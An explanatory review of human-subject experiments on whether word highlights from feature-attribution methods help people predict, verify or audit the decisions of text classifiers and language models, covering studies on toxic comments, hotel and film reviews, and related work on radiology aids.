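# Do highlighted words help people check AI decisions? The human-subject evidence and its bearing on AI oversight

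## What highlights are and what it means for them to help

Feature attribution methods in machine learning score each part of an input for its influence on a model's output. When the input is text, software usually displays the scores as highlights, which are visual marks, most often in colour, meant to show which words matter to the decision. A content moderator might see a comment with two insults in red next to the verdict "toxic". A lawyer might see a contract with some terms shaded darker than others. The practice developed around classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed set of categories (toxic or not, genuine or fake), and developers now apply it to language models, which write free text.

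Researchers hope that highlights will help people oversee models, which make mistakes and which few people want deciding alone in moderation, medicine or law. *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) describes the hope that making models more transparent will let human auditors recognise when a model is likely to be wrong. Researchers have proposed methods far more often than they have tested that idea. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI, or 0.7%, included any kind of human study. The keyword search probably missed some, but it would have had to miss a great many for such studies to be common.

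### How a word gets its score

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. In the example below, every word counts as one token.

Suppose a classifier gives each online comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. (Carton and colleagues trained theirs on the share of people who had called a comment toxic, so three people out of ten made 0.3.) Take an invented comment, "Only a moron would revert this edit", and let the classifier score it at 0.90. Delete "moron", run the classifier on what remains, and the score falls to 0.35. The attribution of "moron" is the difference, 0.55. Then put the word back and repeat the procedure with others:

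| Word removed | Score without it | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| moron | 0.35 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 |
| Only | 0.82 | 0.90 − 0.82 = 0.08 |
| edit | 0.89 | 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01 |

With bold for a dark red and italics for a pale one, the reviewer would see:

*Only* a **moron** would revert this edit.

Researchers call this method occlusion, or word omission. An attribution can also be negative, as when removing a polite word makes the comment look worse. The designer decides how much of this the reader sees. Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, coloured the ten most heavily weighted words of each hotel review, using the same shade for all ten in one version and graded shades of blue in another. Carton and colleagues highlighted words in a single shade of red. On such a display, attributions of 0.55 and 0.08 can look the same.

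Occlusion treats each word independently, a weakness Nguyen (2018) points out in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*. If the comment had said "a moron and an idiot", deleting either insult would leave the other, so the score might barely move, and both words would then get an attribution near zero. *VISTA* (2026), a display of token importance for language models, still uses the method, removing one token at a time and measuring the change.

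Four other approaches recur in the experiments, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sets out the mathematics of each. LIME deletes many random combinations of words, then fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting scores, counting the versions closest to the original most heavily. A word's weight in that sum is its attribution. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which averages how much the score changes when a word is added to the text, over every order in which the words could be added, so two redundant insults would share the credit. The exact calculation needs 2^d evaluations for d words, over a million for a twenty-word comment, and software usually approximates it. Integrated gradients requires access to the model's internals. It moves in small steps from a neutral baseline input to the real one and adds up how sensitive the output is to each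 token along the way. Attention differs from the other three because it is a set of weights that many language models already compute as they run. These weights control how much each token draws on the others, and some tools display them as highlights, although quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can disagree without either being faulty. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the baseline is 0 for both, but the second gets all of it if the baseline is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

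An explanation is faithful if it reflects what drove the model's output, and plausible if it looks convincing to a person. Highlighting "moron" in red is plausible because most people would have picked the same word, but it is faithful only if that word drove the model's output.

### Four tasks for a reviewer

Whether highlights help depends on what the reviewer is trying to do, and the experiments have set people quite different work.

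Some experiments ask people to predict the model's output. These are called simulation tests, and an answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, distinguish two forms, adapted from earlier work by Doshi-Velez and Kim. In forward simulation, people predict the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the model's output for an altered version of that input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the counterfactual form to language models. A predictor guesses the model's answer to a changed question, first without and then with an explanation of the original answer.

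Other experiments hide the model's answer and ask participants to judge the text itself, for example whether a hotel review is genuine. Their judgements are scored against the truth about the review, and the highlights serve as a reading aid.

In verification, the reviewer sees the model's output and decides whether it is correct. Accepting a wrong output is over-reliance, and the missed-error rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers accept. According to Carton and colleagues, an explanation is useful only if people overturn the model's mistakes more often than they disregard its correct outputs.

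Finally, a developer or auditor may want to find out why the model behaved as it did, for example because the model seems to react to a person's name. The result is a diagnosis, which may concern the model as a whole more than any single decision.

A film review that Nguyen reprints shows how far the four can diverge. It calls Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive and says he can be hilarious, but then says this film has none of that humour. The review is negative, but a neural network classified it as positive, and the words that counted most towards that result included "funniest" and "hilarious". Four people could each be given the review with those two words coloured.

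Someone predicting the model's output will probably say "positive" and be right. Someone judging the review with the model's answer hidden will find the task harder, because the colour draws attention to praise of the actor and away from "disappointment", the word that gives the verdict on the film. Nguyen's method ranked "disappointment" among the strongest words against the prediction, so a second colour for opposing words would have changed this. When verifying the answer "positive", a hurried reader may accept it because the two highlighted words are cheerful, while a careful one may notice that both describe Martin's career. For a developer investigating the error, the highlights are a good lead because they suggest that the classifier gave weight to praise regardless of what was being praised.

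So success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested this with pictures of meals and an AI that judged their fat content. Some participants predicted what the AI would decide, and others made the decision themselves with the AI's help. The two groups saw nearly the same explanations, but results on the prediction task did not carry over to the decision task. The researchers argue persuasively that a prediction task forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone with a real decision to make can ignore it. Attribution methods also differ in which tasks they suit. When Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, compared nine methods on three purposes, LIME did well at justifying predictions but scored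 near zero at exposing a poor model. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that faithful explanations suited one task and robust or sparse ones another.

### Blind annotators, baselines and placebos

A blind annotator is a reviewer who must judge from the text, with or without highlights, without seeing the model's answer. Unlike patients in a blind drug trial, who do not know whether they received the drug, blind annotators can see whether their text has highlights. Those who see highlights know that some system has marked the text, and may read differently for that reason alone.

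Highlights can also reveal the classifier's label to people who aren't meant to see it. To prevent this, Lai and Tan used the same colour for words that pointed to "genuine" and words that pointed to "deceptive". The problem was harder for Carton and colleagues, because their classifier tended to highlight nothing in comments that it scored as harmless. A comment with no red therefore hinted that the classifier had labelled it "nontoxic", even to people who were never shown the label.

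Highlights help if reviewers perform better with them than without them. The no-highlight baseline is the condition in which reviewers do the same task on the same text without highlights. Uplift is the gain in a reviewer's performance from a tool, measured against the same reviewer or group without it. If reviewers also see the model's answer, the study has to separate the effect of the answer from the effect of the highlights. Carton and colleagues did this with a two-by-two design (answer shown or hidden, highlights present or absent), assigning 80 people to each condition.

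Highlights on randomly chosen words serve as a placebo control. Highlighting may make a system seem thoughtful whichever words it marks, and if random highlights change people's behaviour as much as real ones, the change can't be credited to the attribution. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) ran a similar check with written explanations. Its 189 participants practised choosing the best age to claim US Social Security benefits. They rated explanations that contained no new information as highly as informative ones, but only the informative ones improved their later choices on the study's payment measure. A study with a placebo still needs a plain baseline, because random highlights might distract people. Real highlights could then do better than random ones but no better than an unmarked page.

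Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at spotting a model's errors. Lai and Tan's classifier judged 87% of the hotel reviews correctly, while people without help were right about half the time. Someone who accepted every answer unread would be 87% accurate but miss every error. Anything that makes people defer to such a model therefore raises their accuracy. Carton and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing comments on which their classifier was right only about half the time, judged by the existing labels.

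Trust should be measured separately, and researchers use the word in two senses. Lai and Tan define it as the percentage of cases in which people follow the model, while Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to rate how far they trusted the AI on a five-point scale. Satisfaction is also a rating. Time is measured in seconds per item. Saving time is valuable if accuracy holds, but it isn't evidence of better judgement, and it may come from skipping the unhighlighted words.

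An explanation can raise one of these quantities without raising the others. Participants in the food study recognised the AI's errors better with the type of explanation they trusted and liked less. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more, mostly where it was wrong, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related, but none can substitute for the others.

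### Token importance as an audit of language models

Researchers now hope that highlights will help people check language models as well as classifiers. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) proposes token highlights as a way to audit models that a company or hospital can query but whose internals it cannot inspect. Plain occlusion is not enough for this because a language model returns sentences instead of one score. The same prompt can also yield different sentences each time, so two answers may differ by chance.

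The method tests one token of the prompt at a time. The software replaces the token with several near neighbours, which are tokens with similar embeddings, or numerical representations of language. It collects many answers to the original prompt and many to each altered one, then converts the answers to embeddings too, so that two sentences recommending the same treatment in different words count as similar. It compares how much the original answers resemble one another with how much they resemble the answers to the altered prompt. The larger the gap, the more the token matters and the darker the software shades it. A statistical test estimates whether chance could explain the difference.

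Two requests for legal advice illustrate the purpose. In one, the words describing the alleged crime have the darkest highlights. In the other, the person's name has a dark highlight even though it should make no difference to the advice, which gives an auditor reason to investigate. The method makes good sense as an aid to finding out why a model behaves as it does, and Rauba and colleagues recommend it as a supplement to other audits. It requires repeated sampling and a suitable embedding, and its results apply only to the model tested. The rank correlation between the word scores of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14.

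Rauba and colleagues also claim that highlights help people check a model's work. In one of their scenarios, a company's AI system has missed a critical clause in a contract. The highlights fall on terms such as "agreement" and "California", and they conclude that this validates the model's behaviour and gives legal teams confidence in its outputs. That conclusion is doubtful, because a model can depend on the right words and still give wrong advice. Their evidence consists of worked examples and experiments that vary the method's settings. A trial with lawyers would be needed to test whether they catch the missed clause more often with a highlighted contract than with a plain one.

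## Predicting the model's answer from highlighted words

Someone who understands how a model decides should be able to predict its decisions, so researchers have relied on simulation tests to find out whether highlights improve understanding. In forward simulation, people predict the model's answer on a new input, such as whether a classifier will call a film review positive or negative. In counterfactual simulation, they predict its answer after a few words of the review have changed.

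### Why the test needs so many mistakes

A good classifier is easy to predict for the wrong reason. People can read the review, decide for themselves whether it is positive, and give that as their prediction. Let *h* be the share of reviews that the person judges correctly and *a* the share that the classifier gets right. With only two labels, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the expected score is

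*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *h*).

The film-review classifier in *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) was right 93.5% of the time. A reader who is right 95% of the time would match its answer on about 89% of reviews without learning anything about it, which leaves little room for highlights to improve the reader's predictions. If the researchers pick reviews so that the classifier is wrong on half of them, the same reader would match it on only 50%, and could do better only by anticipating its mistakes.

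Hase and Bansal included equal numbers of true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives, and checked that participants understood the mix. For counterfactual tests, they chose edits that changed the model's answer half the time, so that people couldn't do well by just repeating the original answer.

Some later studies did not take this precaution. In *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023), participants were already good at predicting the model's answers before they saw any explanation, and the explanations did not help. That result is hard to interpret because the starting accuracy was so high. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) used texts on which the models were 80–90% accurate. It also showed people the explanation alongside the text when they had to predict the model's answer, which is a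 separate problem.

### Highlights on the tested text, and answer leakage

Nguyen asked crowd workers to guess the label that a small neural network had given to a text in which ten or twenty words were highlighted. The texts were film reviews or newsgroup messages about Christianity or atheism. The workers knew that the network could be wrong. On the reviews, 445 people made 8,100 judgements, and on the messages, 406 people made 7,200. The highlights came from word omission, LIME with 500 or 5,000 samples, or a gradient method that measures how sensitive the output is to each word. Some texts had random highlights as a control.

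On the film reviews, workers matched the network's answer 52% of the time with random highlights and 80–87% of the time with real ones. On the newsgroup messages, the figures were 62% and 74–79%. Real highlights also helped where the network was wrong. With ten words chosen by omission, workers correctly predicted the network's answer for 85% of the negative reviews it had classified as positive and 78% of the positive reviews it had classified as negative. With ten random words, the figures were 58% and 36%.

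The size of the benefit is uncertain because nobody read the texts without highlights. The network had classified about 62% of the film reviews in the test correctly, so someone who judged every review correctly and assumed that the network had too would have predicted its answer about 62% of the time. Workers with random highlights scored ten points lower, probably because the random words distracted them. If so, comparing them with workers who saw the real highlights overstates the benefit. However, workers with the real highlights scored 80–87%, which is also well above 62%.

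Highlights failed when people couldn't tell which label a word supported. In one message from the atheism newsgroup, the marked words included "thank", "mail", "discussions" and "seminary". All the marked words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup, and the network had labelled the message "Christianity". Deleting a small share of the words changed its answer, so the highlights were faithful by that measure. Workers still guessed "atheism", the obvious answer to anyone who read the message. Nguyen suggests people would have done better if they had also seen the words that counted against the label, such as "atheists".

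People could score highly in this experiment without understanding the network, because the highlights can reveal its answer, a problem known as answer leakage. Every real method picked out words that supported the label the network had already chosen. A worker who saw "funniest" and "hilarious" in colour could answer "positive" without knowing how the network would treat another review. Pruthi and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a tool marks the first word when the model's answer is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Anyone who noticed the pattern would predict every answer correctly without learning the model's reasons.

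*The Explanation Game* (2020) takes this approach furthest. Two annotators saw only the selected words of each film review, shuffled into a cloud, and guessed the label from them. This measures how well the words communicate an answer, which is reasonable to study but different from knowing how the model works.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats leakage as a problem for written explanations only, on the grounds that highlights of the input contain no additional information. That is a mistake. The words were already in the text, but the choice of which ones to mark was not. Choosing ten words out of several hundred is more than enough to convey a yes or a no. (In verification, leakage does no harm, since the reviewer has the model's answer anyway.)

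Highlights can stay on the tested item without giving away the answer if their position is unrelated to it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with line charts instead of text in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Each chart had one meaningful stretch, a peak for class A or a valley for class B, among random peaks and valleys of similar size. The highlight marked the place, but participants had to work out for themselves that the shape mattered. The "AI" was a fixed rule rather than a real model, so the researchers knew exactly how accurate each highlight was.

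The 200 participants practised on 20 charts with feedback and then predicted the model's answers for 20 more. The 51 people who saw perfectly placed highlights were right 69% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but many of them stayed near chance and only 14 could describe the rule afterwards. When the highlight covered only 70% of the meaningful stretch, accuracy dropped to 54%. So highlighting the right place helps some people, but they still have much to work out when the highlight doesn't contain the answer.

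### Highlights on the examples only

Hase and Bansal avoided direct leakage in forward simulation by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 predictions. Some of these predictions concerned single sentences from film reviews, and others concerned tabular records of individuals, from which a model predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year.

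Each student worked with one of five kinds of explanation. LIME listed five words or facts with their weights. Anchor gave a rule, for example that the presence of a certain word makes the answer very likely. The decision-boundary method edited the input step by step until the answer changed. The prototype method showed the most similar known case and scored the words that made the two alike. A composite combined all four. All five give more information than coloured text, but LIME and the prototype method both rely on scores for individual words.

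In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the answers to the same new inputs again. They could not consult the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's answers to edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of its answer to the original input.

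The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the explanations, with both types of test combined. Average accuracy beforehand was 62.7% for text and 70.7% for tabular data.

| Explanation | Text | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 |

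Only the gain from LIME on tabular data was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the answers by type of test instead, the prototype method showed a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation, but a loss of 2.6 points in forward simulation. They suggest that its explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. No method clearly helped with text. LIME probably did better on tables because every record has the same few fields, so what a student learns about the weight of education in one record applies to the next, whereas most words in one film review don't appear in the next.

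The margins of error in the table run from about 9 to 13 points, so LIME could have raised accuracy on text by ten points or lowered it by almost nine. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also object to the order of the rounds, in which everyone predicted the same items first without explanations and then with them. Practice alone could have improved the second score. This weakens the two positive results more than the negative ones, because practice should have made the explanations look better than they were. The two groupings also contain twenty comparisons in total, so even if no explanation worked, about one would probably pass the usual threshold for significance by luck.

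One edited sentence shows why word weights are a poor guide to the effect of an edit. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. An algorithm then replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the model's answer changed to negative. LIME had included the three original words among its top five, but their weights were below 0.04 against a baseline of 0.91, which gave no reason to expect a reversal. Anchor had given "bittersweet" as the condition for a positive answer, which did not help once that word was replaced. Only 7 of 13 predictions made with explanations were correct.

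The students also rated, on a scale of 1 to 7, whether each explanation showed them why the model had reached its answer. LIME got the highest average rating on text, 4.8, even though it raised the students' accuracy on text by only one point. Ratings didn't predict accuracy in general either. In the counterfactual test on text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 points.

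People's confidence can be just as misleading. Hong and Roth ran a counterfactual test on GPT-4 in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), using written explanations instead of highlights. Their 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to an altered version. With explanations, average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, while accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth count the accuracy gain as an improvement, but it amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

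Pruthi and colleagues tested highlights on full film reviews. Each of 30 crowd workers read 40 reviews with highlights explaining the model's predictions, and had to predict the model's answers on another 20 without highlights. Half the reviews were ones the model had got wrong. Workers who had practised with LIME highlights predicted the model's answer correctly 68% of the time, compared with 69% for attention highlights and 75% for random highlights.

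None of these differences is statistically significant. The p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least this large if the highlights made no difference, was 0.35 for random highlights against LIME and 0.14 for random highlights against attention. Each group had about ten people, with 20 test reviews per person, and random highlights led LIME by less than one and a half reviews per person. These results don't show that random highlights teach people more than real ones. The experiment also found no evidence that real highlights teach people anything, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit and had no group that practised without highlights.

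### Letting people edit the text

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, thought that predicting a model's answer might be too hard for people who had seen only a few examples. Someone might know that certain words push the model towards "fake" without knowing the combined effect of all the words in a review. So the researchers also asked people to edit the text to make the model less confident in its answer.

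The texts were genuine and fake hotel reviews. People are only about 60% accurate at telling them apart, so participants could not predict the model's answers well by judging the reviews themselves, even without extra model errors in the sample. The main classifier, built on the language model BERT, was right 89.8% of the time. For each review, the 173 participants guessed the classifier's answer and then had up to three minutes to edit the text, with the classifier's answer and confidence updating as they typed. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but could not change the experience the review described. There were 20 practice reviews and 10 test reviews, with one test after every two practice reviews so that participants had less to remember. Highlights appeared only during practice, after the participant had guessed.

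No explanation significantly improved the guesses. Participants without explanations were right 57% of the time, and the groups with explanations ranged from 56% to 61%. The formula above gives 58% for someone who is 60% accurate at spotting fakes and assumes that the classifier agrees, so people may have been doing little more than judging the reviews themselves. The researchers pooled guesses from practice and test, which would partly hide any later improvement because the early guesses came before people had much chance to learn.

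Editing produced clearer differences. The table shows how often participants got the BERT classifier to change its answer.

| Explanation during practice | Practice | Test, without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME highlights | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients highlights | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Highlights from a simpler model | 32.2% | 21.3% |
| The same, plus a list of cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

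Integrated gradients helped people while the highlights were on the screen, but the advantage almost disappeared without them. The same happened with a second classifier, a logistic regression model that gives each word a fixed weight. Participants who saw those weights as highlights changed the model's answer in 37% of practice reviews, compared with 8% for those who did not. In the test, without highlights, the figures were 16% and 15%. The highlights thus helped people edit the current text but taught them little they could apply to the next one.

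LIME did not help even during practice, although people followed its highlights closely. The first word they replaced was among the top fifth of highlighted words 67% of the time, compared with 51% for integrated gradients. But editing the words LIME highlighted reduced the model's confidence less.

A description of the model as a whole helped most. Arora and colleagues ran the BERT classifier on about 13,700 other hotel reviews and trained a simple model, with one weight per word, to imitate its answers. The simple model agreed with BERT 88% of the time. One group saw highlights based on the simple model's weights, and another saw the same highlights plus the 20 words that counted most towards "genuine" and the 20 that counted most towards "fake".

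People who had been given the word lists changed the classifier's answer in 32% of test reviews, compared with 12% for people without explanations, even though the lists were no longer visible. About one in five of their edits used a listed word. People who saw highlights from the simpler model without the lists changed the answer in 21% of reviews, which fell just short of a significant difference from the control group. The lists show which words matter across thousands of reviews, while people with only highlights have to work that out one review at a time. The lists did not improve people's guesses of the classifier's answer, which were right 56% of the time.

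### Whether people saw too few examples

Pruthi and colleagues suspect that nobody can learn how a model behaves from a few dozen examples, and that these experiments were therefore bound to find little. When they trained AI systems on a thousand or more examples to predict the model's answers, attention highlights improved accuracy. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models used as predictors can bypass the explanations. A simulated participant in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) reached 94% accuracy with only 16 LIME examples, compared with 82% for Hase and Bansal's students. But it also received the explanation for each item it had to predict, so the difference may be due to explanations giving away the answers.

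Memory was certainly a difficulty. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said that they struggled to retain what they had learned by the time they had to predict. Yet Arora and colleagues tested people every few minutes and let them see the model's response to about 225 different inputs, and their guesses were no better for the explanations. (Those inputs were mostly edited versions of the same 30 reviews, so they offered less variety than the number suggests.)

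Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, used a task that did not require participants to remember examples. The 64 participants predicted whether an image classifier would detect a cat or a horse in a new photograph while looking at 12 similar photographs and the classifier's results for them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps, the image equivalent of highlights, on the 12 examples. Those who saw heatmaps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the others, a small but statistically significant gain.

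Participants in both groups overestimated the classifier's accuracy, predicting that it would be right in 67% of cases when it was right in only 43%. When the classifier was wrong, their predictions were worse than chance, with 47% correct when it detected an animal that wasn't there and 37% correct when it missed one.

Heatmaps can help people predict a classifier's answers after only a few examples. Colin and colleagues ran three image experiments with 1,150 participants, each of whom saw 15 examples. Heatmaps appeared only during training, not at test. A separate group of people served as the comparison, which removes the practice effect the researchers had criticised. One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People who had seen the best heatmaps correctly predicted its answer 84% of the time, compared with 63% for people who had seen none.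 Heatmaps also helped with a classifier of leaves. They didn't help with a classifier that often confused two species of fox, whose useful regions looked much alike. Colin and colleagues attribute this to heatmaps showing where to look but not what to look for.

In Baer and colleagues' chart experiment, the group with perfect highlights also did reliably better than chance by the seventh practice chart. The number of examples people need therefore depends on what they have to learn. A single rule that applies to every case, such as snow behind the animal, can become obvious in minutes. But a text classifier may weight thousands of different words, and 40 reviews will contain only a fraction of them.

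The objection is fair to that extent, and larger studies might find that highlights slowly teach people to predict a text classifier. Even so, reviewers trained this way would need to study far more examples than these participants did before they could expect to benefit. Arora and colleagues' word lists are more promising, since software can go through the thousands of reviews and give people the result.

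## Judging a text with highlights when the model's answer is hidden

Reviewers may benefit from a classifier's highlights without understanding the classifier, if the highlights lead them to the sentence that matters and they can judge it for themselves. Several experiments have tested this with people who could not see the model's answer. Lai and Tan found a small but statistically significant gain from one-colour highlights on hotel reviews. In most of the other studies, highlights changed how fast people worked or which mistakes they made, but did not make them more accurate.

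### Toxic comments

Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so Carton and colleagues asked people to predict other people's judgments. First, 108 crowd workers rated comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, with 54 workers rating each comment. Then 480 different workers each read 48 comments and guessed what share of the first group had called each one toxic: less than a quarter, a quarter to a half, a half to three quarters, or more. They earned five cents for every correct guess on top of a fixed fee.

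On ordinary comments, the classifier chose the correct band out of these four 86% of the time. The experiment used harder comments, with equal numbers from each band according to the existing labels. Measured against the new ratings from the first phase, the classifier was right on 37.5% of these comments, compared with 54.4% for people without help.

With 80 people in each of the six conditions, the researchers expected an 80% chance of detecting a five-point change in accuracy.

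| What participants saw with the comment | Accuracy | Rated too low | Rated too high | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54.4% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.16 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.75 |
| Model's answer | 52.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.87 |
| Answer and highlights | 52.4% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 9.95 |
| Answer and one highlighted passage | 52.6% | 35.7% | 11.6% | 10.65 |
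| Answer and highlighted keywords | 51.8% | 34.6% | 13.5% | 9.88 |

Carton and colleagues call the two middle columns the false negative and false positive rates. These rates and accuracy add up to 100% in every row, so the rates must be shares of all guesses, where a false negative is a comment that someone placed in too low a band and a false positive is one placed in too high a band.

The first two rows compare people's accuracy with and without highlights when the model's answer was hidden. Accuracy was three points lower with highlights, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29 after correction for multiple comparisons). The planned sample implies a margin of error of about 3.5 points on that difference. Highlights may therefore have lowered accuracy by several points or made no difference, but they are unlikely to have raised it by more than one. They had a clearer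 effect on the types of errors people made. People underrated toxicity more often with highlights (p = 0.004) and overrated it less often (p = 0.034).

Showing the model's answer did not help either. It raised people's agreement with the model from 43% to 54%, so they did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong. When the researchers added highlights to the answer, accuracy and agreement barely changed, but the time per comment fell from 11.87 to 9.95 seconds (p = 0.032). That cancelled the extra time people had spent reconciling the model's answer with their own. With the answer hidden, highlights saved only 0.4 seconds, which could easily be due to chance.

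The last two rows are for simpler highlights. One version marked only the most toxic passage, and the other marked words from a fixed list of offensive terms, regardless of context. Neither differed significantly from the full version. But about half of the comments had little or no highlighting in any version, so this was a weak test of differences between the versions.

Carton and colleagues suggest that participants could find the offensive words without help, and that the hard part was guessing how the public would react to them. That seems right, because someone who sees "moron" in red still has to decide whether 40% or 60% of readers would object to it. However, the highlights came from a classifier that did worse than the people it was supposed to help, and highlights from a better one might have been useful.

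### What an unmarked text suggests

The shift towards underrating probably comes from how the classifier worked. It consisted of two neural networks trained together. The first selected words from the comment, and the second scored the comment from those words alone. Training rewarded the pair for accurate scores and short selections and penalised them for missing toxic words, which is why the classifier tended to highlight nothing in comments that seemed harmless.

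A reader may assume that the software has checked and cleared a comment with no highlights. The invented comment "Another triumph from our resident genius" contains no insulting word, so a classifier might well leave it unhighlighted, and a reader used to looking for red highlights may miss the sarcasm. A reader can also miss a veiled threat if the red falls on a mild swear word in the sentence before it. Carton and colleagues similarly suggest that people concentrate on the highlighted text and neglect the rest.

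Their results when people could see the model's answer support this. Highlights made people less likely to agree when the model called a comment toxic, and more likely to agree when it called a comment nontoxic and there was nothing to highlight. People were thus more willing to dispute the evidence they were shown than to question a lack of evidence. The classifier also underrated toxicity much more often than it overrated it (39.6% against 22.9%), so its highlights pushed people towards its more common mistake without revealing its exact answers. Annotators who couldn't see the model's answers agreed with it 43.2% of the time without highlights and 43.6% with them.

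Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in breast cancer screening, where software draws boxes around suspicious areas of an X-ray. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, describe an earlier experiment in which volunteers with brief training looked for cancers. When the software failed to mark a cancer or marked the wrong place, these volunteers missed more cancers than people who had no software. Kunar and Watson then found that a mild warning that the boxes could mislead had no effect. A stronger warning that told people to ignore the boxes reduced the misses caused by wrong boxes when half of the images contained a growth. When only a tenth of the images contained one, which is closer to real screening, the stronger warning reduced false alarms but not misses.

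Another remedy is to ask people for a first judgement before showing them any marks. Carton and colleagues suggest this for text, but note that it would lose much of the time saving. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* tested it on X-rays, and people who searched first and then saw the software's boxes missed fewer cancers overall. However, they missed 11% of the cancers that the software had marked correctly, compared with 6% for people who saw the boxes from the start.

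Experienced readers may be less easily misled by missing highlights. In *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions*, readers found 29 cancer cases that the software had left unmarked, and the paper concludes from this that missing boxes did not mislead them. The finding shows that readers still looked outside the boxes, but leaves open whether they would have found more cancers without any boxes. A small growth in an X-ray is harder to see than a sentence in a short comment, so the effect may be weaker in text. The evidence for text comes mainly from one experiment by Carton and colleagues.

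### Better and worse highlights

In *Understanding the Impact of Text Highlighting in Crowdsourcing Tasks*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2019) controlled the quality of the highlights, so their results can partly show whether better highlights would have helped. They gave crowd workers three tasks. In the first two, workers read the abstract of a scientific paper and decided whether the study involved older adults (one task) or technology for online social interaction (the other). In the third, they decided whether an Amazon review was about a book.

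Other crowd workers had done these tasks and highlighted the passages that supported their answers. Two of the researchers graded the 2,722 highlights, counting one as useful if it would help someone reach the right answer and not useful if it gave no relevant information or could lead to the wrong answer. In the first experiment, 1,337 workers saw plain texts, texts with everyone's highlights combined, or sets of texts in which 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% had useful highlights. The researchers told workers only that the highlights *might* make the task easier, and showed none of them a classifier's answer.

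The table gives medians for each task.

| Task | Accuracy, plain text | Accuracy, all highlights useful | Seconds, plain text | Seconds, fastest highlight condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 67% | 78% | 12.75 | 12.41 (combined) |
| Social technology | 67% | 67% | 32.52 | 18.51 (0% useful) |
| Book reviews | 94% | 94% | 15.62 | 9.45 (100% useful) |

Even the best highlights did not significantly improve accuracy over plain text on any task. The first task showed an 11-point difference in favor of the highlights, but accuracy there did not differ significantly between the conditions (p = 0.51). Workers on that task gave only about eight judgements each, so their individual scores were coarse, and the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

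Poor highlights lowered accuracy on the book reviews, where workers who saw useful highlights on only a third of the texts did worse than every other group, including those who saw plain text. On the social technology task, the only significant difference was between workers whose highlights were all useful and those whose highlights were all useless.

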